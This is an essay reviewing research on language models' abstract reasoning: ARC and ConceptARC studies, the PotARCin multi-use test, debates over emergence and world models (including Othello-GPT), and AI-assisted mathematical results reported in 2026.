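Reasoning models became famous partly for their success on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, with one grid in each pair showing the other after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only basic ideas about objects, numbers and space, which he considers close to innate in people. The best program in a 2024 contest solved about 54% of a hidden set. Soon afterward, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 88% of a similar set, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

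*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models were solving such puzzles with the ideas Chollet had in mind. The researchers used ConceptARC, a simpler set that Mitchell's group published in 2023. Each of its 480 test items is built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to produce each grid and state the rule in words. At its best setting, o3 got 77% of the grids right, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%, compared with 73% for people.

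The models received each grid as a table of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on, and this sometimes led them to strange rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude identified it. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by color number, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples only by coincidence, and Gemini's grid was wrong. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least common colors, put their numbers in order and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

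According to Mitchell's summary, when the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. For o3 and Gemini, about 27% of correct grids came with a rule that either failed on the examples or fit them without capturing the concept. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. As with BERT's score on arguments, the number of correct answers made the models look more capable than they were.

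However, the gap between people and models may be smaller than it appears from these figures. Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids, mostly because the rules were missing or unclear, so Mitchell's 90% must exclude those grids. Counting them all as failures would lower the figure for people to about 75%. That would wrongly count anyone who saw the rule but didn't write it down properly, and nobody knows how many people that was.

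People also worked from colored pictures, and might have come up with odd numerical rules if they had seen digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that the claims about o3's humanlike reasoning were based on its scores with digits, so those are the scores to examine. I think this reply answers the claims about o3 but leaves the comparison with people unsettled.

A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the grid matched the rule, right or wrong. This makes the rules worth studying, but a model could produce a grid in some other way and then describe it. The rules also varied between attempts. When each model tried 48 items three times, its rules for an item fell into the same category all three times in only slightly more than half of the cases.

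With pictures instead of digits, accuracy understated, rather than overstated, how often the models found the intended rule. Even when the models could run programs to analyze the pictures, o3 got only 29% of the grids right, but it stated the intended rule 40% of the time. The figures were 7% and 14% for Claude, and 6% and 24% for Gemini. The models often misjudged even the size of the grid, so they could find the rule and still fail to apply it.

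Psychologists have had the same problem with babies. Young babies don't search for a hidden toy, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers have argued that they do know, but can't yet remember or coordinate the steps of a search. If Gemini deserves credit for a rule it could not carry out, Webb and colleagues have a point in wanting to credit GPT-4 with analogies it could not solve without help.

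*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models have the right rule without relying on how they describe it. The team wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, with ten test grids per puzzle. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Someone who had worked out the rule would occasionally get a grid wrong, but not this often.

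Mondorf and colleagues tested only fairly small models that anyone can download, so the leading commercial models might do much better. They also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. It solved all ten grids on 2% of puzzles after training on three examples of each, and on 58% after training on 24, a higher rate than any of the language models achieved. Mitchell and Krakauer had described learning from little data as typical of human understanding, and this network needed a lot of data.

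Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how Qwen3.5-27B represents the puzzles internally. Puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, tend to have similar representations, even when the puzzles look very different. At the layer where this was clearest, a puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation 73% of the time (chance is 50%). For concepts such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. So the model does form abstractions, but they match the operations better than the puzzle makers' concepts. The researchers have not yet shown that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

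### PotARCin: five uses of one rule

People who have understood a rule can usually do more with it than complete one grid. They can explain it, spot a mistake or make up an example. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, released in September, apply this idea to the original ARC puzzles. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term that Marina Mancoridis and colleagues introduced in 2025 for cases where a model can define a concept but not use it. After seeing a puzzle's examples, a model has to do five things, each in a fresh conversation:

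- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much
- work backward from a finished grid to one that could have produced it

The group tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. On ARC's 400 public training puzzles, the models produced the right grid 63% to 89% of the time, but succeeded at all five uses on 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the group made by hand, the models succeeded at all five uses 1% to 8% of the time.

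The models' ranking also changed. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score, but it succeeded at all five uses on 39% of the training puzzles, compared with 21% for MiniMax. An ordinary ARC score therefore does not reliably predict which model can use a rule flexibly.

Part of the drop is expected because the solver must succeed at every task. A solver with an 85% chance of success at each of five independent tasks has only a 44% chance of succeeding at all of them. The models did better than this calculation predicts, because a puzzle that is easy in one task tends to be easy in others. To test whether varying the task reveals more failures than repeating it, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one task repeated five times. This small difference nearly disappeared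 when they excluded the task of making up new pairs (15.0% against 14.4%). Much of what PotARCin detects may be ordinary unreliability, which is still a problem for anyone who depends on the model.

Beger and colleagues also argue that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program for a training puzzle but failed at another use of the rule, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. But an answer that breaks a rule will nearly always disagree with a correct program for that rule, so the figure was almost certain to be low. The models also couldn't consult their programs, because each use began in a fresh conversation. The result does show that writing a correct program doesn't guarantee success at other uses of the rule.

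It is also unclear how well people would do. The group kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three team members who hadn't written it could produce the right grid. Nobody ran a formal study in which people attempted all five uses, and most people can't write a program. The judging task may sometimes be unfair, because a puzzle's examples can fit more than one rule. On the new puzzles, the models accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong pairs that people had made, and some of those pairs might be right under another reasonable rule.

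The two sets of puzzles are not directly comparable either. The new ones are probably harder, and at least some of the models had trained on the public ones. To limit the cost, the group mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort, which probably lowered their scores. On ConceptARC, going from low to medium effort had raised o3's score from 68% to 77%.

The leading models now score close to the maximum on the original ARC test, known as ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues have responded with ARC-AGI-2, which has much harder puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation with ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to act in an interactive setting. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the models tested in the PotARCin study, so its results may already understate what the best models can do. The newer models should be straightforward to test because the group has published its code and the 50 new puzzles,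 though future models may train on the puzzles.

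## Capability, intelligence and the record of AI systems in use

Experiments with puzzles mostly infer what a model has learned from its answers. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, their second paper together, Mitchell and David Krakauer ask what must also be true inside a model before anyone credits it with something new. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) examine the term "emergence", which AI researchers had borrowed from complexity science. They posted a preprint in 2025 and published the paper in 2026.

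### What counts as emergence

Engineers predict how water will flow using equations for a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. They don't need to track the position and momentum of every molecule, although in principle one could predict the flow that way. Physicists use the term coarse-graining for replacing a great deal of small-scale detail with a few variables that still predict what the system will do.

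Krakauer and colleagues hold that any claim of emergence must show at least that the parts of a system have become organized in a way that makes a shorter description possible. The change doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

AI researchers had been using the word "emergent" differently. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lacked it, large models had it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

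The scoring may account for much of this jump, because an answer counts only if every digit is correct. Suppose each answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right or wrong independently. The chance of a correct answer is then the cube of the chance of a correct digit, so the three scores correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. That looks much more like steady progress, especially as the largest model is 13 times the size of the middle one. In 2023 another group found that some of the jumps Wei and colleagues had reported disappeared under smoother measures. Other researchers doubt that all of them do.

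Krakauer and colleagues argue that even a real jump in capability would not be enough to show emergence. Adding the final loop to a useless computer program may make it work all at once, but nothing has emerged. They also contrast language models with water, whose molecules are simple and alike and whose order comes from how those molecules interact. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters to fit a vast amount of human writing, so the model may simply reproduce knowledge from that writing. Emergence can still occur in such systems, as it does in brains and flocks of birds, but researchers have to look inside them to find it.

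Krakauer and colleagues accept unpublished work on a convolutional network (a type often used for images) as showing an emergent capability. The network's internal encoding changed in kind at the point where its error peaked and began to fall again. Krakauer and colleagues also mention a study in which a language model's error dropped sharply as it acquired a new internal structure for syntax.

### The network that learned Othello

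The most widely cited evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, of the same general type as a language model, to continue lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. According to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, the trained network made illegal moves 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

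The researchers used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a simple program that learns to read some fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether the network uses it by altering the activity so that the probe reads a different board. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation*, a later analysis, reports that the network then makes moves legal on the new board.

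This is a good example of coarse-graining. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. A network that represents the position can ignore the order of the earlier moves, much as an engineer can ignore individual molecules.

Krakauer and colleagues consider the network's internal board only a possible case of emergence. They see "only weak evidence" that the board is responsible for the network's predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments that altered it. Their other reservation is more convincing. One study concluded that the network's internal model was a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules instead of a compact general one. But that concerns how the network works out the position, and it could use many narrow rules to do so and still base its predictions on the result.

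In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), Mitchell asked whether language models mostly retrieve what they have memorized, rely on a great many brittle shortcuts, or have something like the robust world models that people use. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world works. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, also from 2025, she concluded that there was some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow domains, such as Othello, chess and mazes, but no strong evidence of abstract ones in language models. She also noted that the term "world model" has no rigorous definition. In March 2026 she told Riley that she didn't think language models yet had the world models they would need to deal with novelty.

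### More with less

Krakauer and colleagues would not call a language model intelligent just because it has an emergent capability. A calculator contains efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic, but it can't relate one method to another or adapt one to a new purpose. A physicist who knows that gravity weakens with the square of the distance can apply the same idea to electric charge and sound. They define emergent intelligence as the internal use of such compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems. This means doing "more with less", whereas a growing collection of separate skills does "more with more". They argue that language models show emergent capability at best and have not been shown to have emergent intelligence.

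This definition partly settles the question in advance, because it requires a system to learn and solve problems quickly and with little energy, and a network trained on a large share of the internet has not learned that way. Krakauer and colleagues also write that intelligence is "only incidentally a matter of capability", so it is unclear what a model could do that would count as evidence of intelligence. Size is also a poor guide. The human brain has far more connections than GPT-3 had parameters, and much of the brain's efficiency comes from evolution.

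The rest of the definition is testable. Researchers can check whether a model uses one internal method for problems that look different, or whether it can adapt a method after a short explanation. Krakauer and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys and people learned to pair arbitrary symbols, where the right pairs depended on a hidden context. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that tracked the context. People could also develop it within minutes when someone explained the task to them. Krakauer and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. Models often follow a new instruction at once, but it is unclear whether the instruction reorganizes their internal activity in a similar way. This should be easier to study in models than in people, because researchers can record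 everything that happens in the network.

### Jagged intelligence

In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell discusses the "jagged intelligence" of AI models, which perform excellently on some problems but fail surprisingly on similar ones. A person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at related things, but she argues that this isn't true of AI.

Most of the evidence she gives is older than the essay:

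- **2018:** A network that classified skin lesions was more likely to call one malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one.
- **2023 or later:** GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on newer ones. It had probably seen the older problems.
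- **2025 (Mitchell's date):** Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis.

These cases show how a test can mislead, but they are weak evidence about the models of June 2026, and the skin-lesion network wasn't a language model.

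Mitchell's argument about jobs depends less on particular models. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell argues that this happened because benchmarks measure separate tasks, while most jobs require people to see how tasks fit together and adapt when something changes. She writes that benchmark performance "rarely predicts" what an AI system can do in the real world.

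Mitchell was more impressed by AI in the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), recorded in July and published in August. She said she would never have dreamed that training on huge amounts of human language and images could achieve so much. The mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded her that in 2021 she had said machines couldn't transfer their brilliance to new domains. She replied that language models are trained on everything, so in some sense "they don't have to transfer anything". This may be right, but it makes her earlier claim very hard to test, because people outside the companies can't be sure a problem is new to a model if they don't know what it was trained on.

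Strogatz also brought up the unit distance problem, a question about points in a plane that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 and an OpenAI model had solved in May by connecting two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way. Mitchell called this creative, but it reminded her of an old discovery program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which combined ideas by the hundred and left a person to pick out the few good ones. She wondered how many wrong paths the new model had taken, and whether success in mathematics would lead to success elsewhere, which Deep Blue's 1997 victory at chess had not done.

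### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Four months after the interview, AI helped to solve a much more famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth curve. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on the Lean community blog.

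Alpöge guided the work closely at first. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he explains that he had been combining two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He steered Claude to an analogous situation in the real problem, and then Claude "far outpaced" him.

He gives one example for mathematicians. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a version of the hypothesis in a different number system. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, and anything like this is hard to find among the whole numbers. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, a technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain's length should be about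 the square root of X.

Mitchell holds that understanding is largely a matter of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. Finding a substitute for multiplicity among the whole numbers is an analogy of this kind. Alpöge seems to have supplied the beginning of the analogy, and Claude an important later part.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, thinks AI could not have found the proof alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses Alpöge's extensive guidance. Alpöge had also prepared for the problem since his student days, according to a passage of the statement quoted by Borretti (2026) in *Re*. Determining how much his guidance and preparation mattered would take a control experiment in which the same model worked with a less expert partner or alone.

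Even so, the proof weakens Mitchell's claim that AI systems struggle with problems that differ enough from their training data, at least in mathematics. Claude had no finished proof to memorize, and it couldn't have been right for the wrong reasons, because Lean checks every step. But the result fits well with Mitchell's long-held view that things people find hard can be easy for machines, which she applied to pure mathematics in the interview.

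It is harder to say whether the proof does more with less. At seventeen million lines, the original seems to do the opposite, and Marcus called it "hardly elegant". But on November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version proves the same theorems and passed all his checks. It is about 230 times shorter, so most of the original's length had little to do with the ideas the proof needed.

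*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the original version, summarizes the argument in three sentences as one hard estimate about primes followed by two well-understood steps. The 265 pages of explanation that Rubinstein had drafted for human readers by November 22 still took the estimate's main ingredients from the Lean proof. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026), Dehaye, a mathematician who had hoped to find a much shorter version himself, still did not consider the shortened proof elegant. Mathematicians may yet extract a few ideas from it that work elsewhere, which is what Krakauer and colleagues would want to see.

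Other results from 2026 make Mitchell's comparison with Lenat's program less convincing. The Jacobian conjecture said that if a polynomial map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown the conjecture to be false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. In August, Claude made progress on a question about the Riemann zeta function other than the Riemann hypothesis itself. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* that the problem had needed a "new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

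Nobody knows how far this ability extends. Williams (2026) suggests in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Deep Blue is an imperfect precedent for this because it could only play chess, while Claude can also attempt many other kinds of work, such as writing prose and software, though it may not do them all well.

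Mitchell said in the Quanta Magazine interview that a language model can write a coherent short story but will often fail in odd ways when someone asks it questions about that story. She didn't give figures or name the models, so the example can't show how common such failures still are.

### Looking inside

Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she hopes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal activity does, will explain what models can do and which mistakes they are likely to make, but that she didn't think anyone had found the right way to do it yet.

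This is awkward for Krakauer and colleagues, who want internal evidence before they will speak of emergence. If researchers can't obtain it for the largest models, emergent intelligence will remain unproven whether or not the models have it. The paper cites work by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, who found that they could apparently describe a model's mechanisms faithfully only with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Krakauer and his coauthors compare this to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way. But a complete record of the molecules in a glass of water would also look hopelessly complicated.

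Years ago, Mitchell and the physicist Jim Crutchfield used simulated evolution to produce cellular automata (grids of simple cells that change according to their neighbors) that could solve computational problems. They found a simpler way to describe how the best ones worked, treating certain moving patterns as particles that collided according to rules. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell said that today's AI systems also have emergent computations that are hard to find, "but they're there". That is a stronger claim than she and the Krakauers made in their paper.
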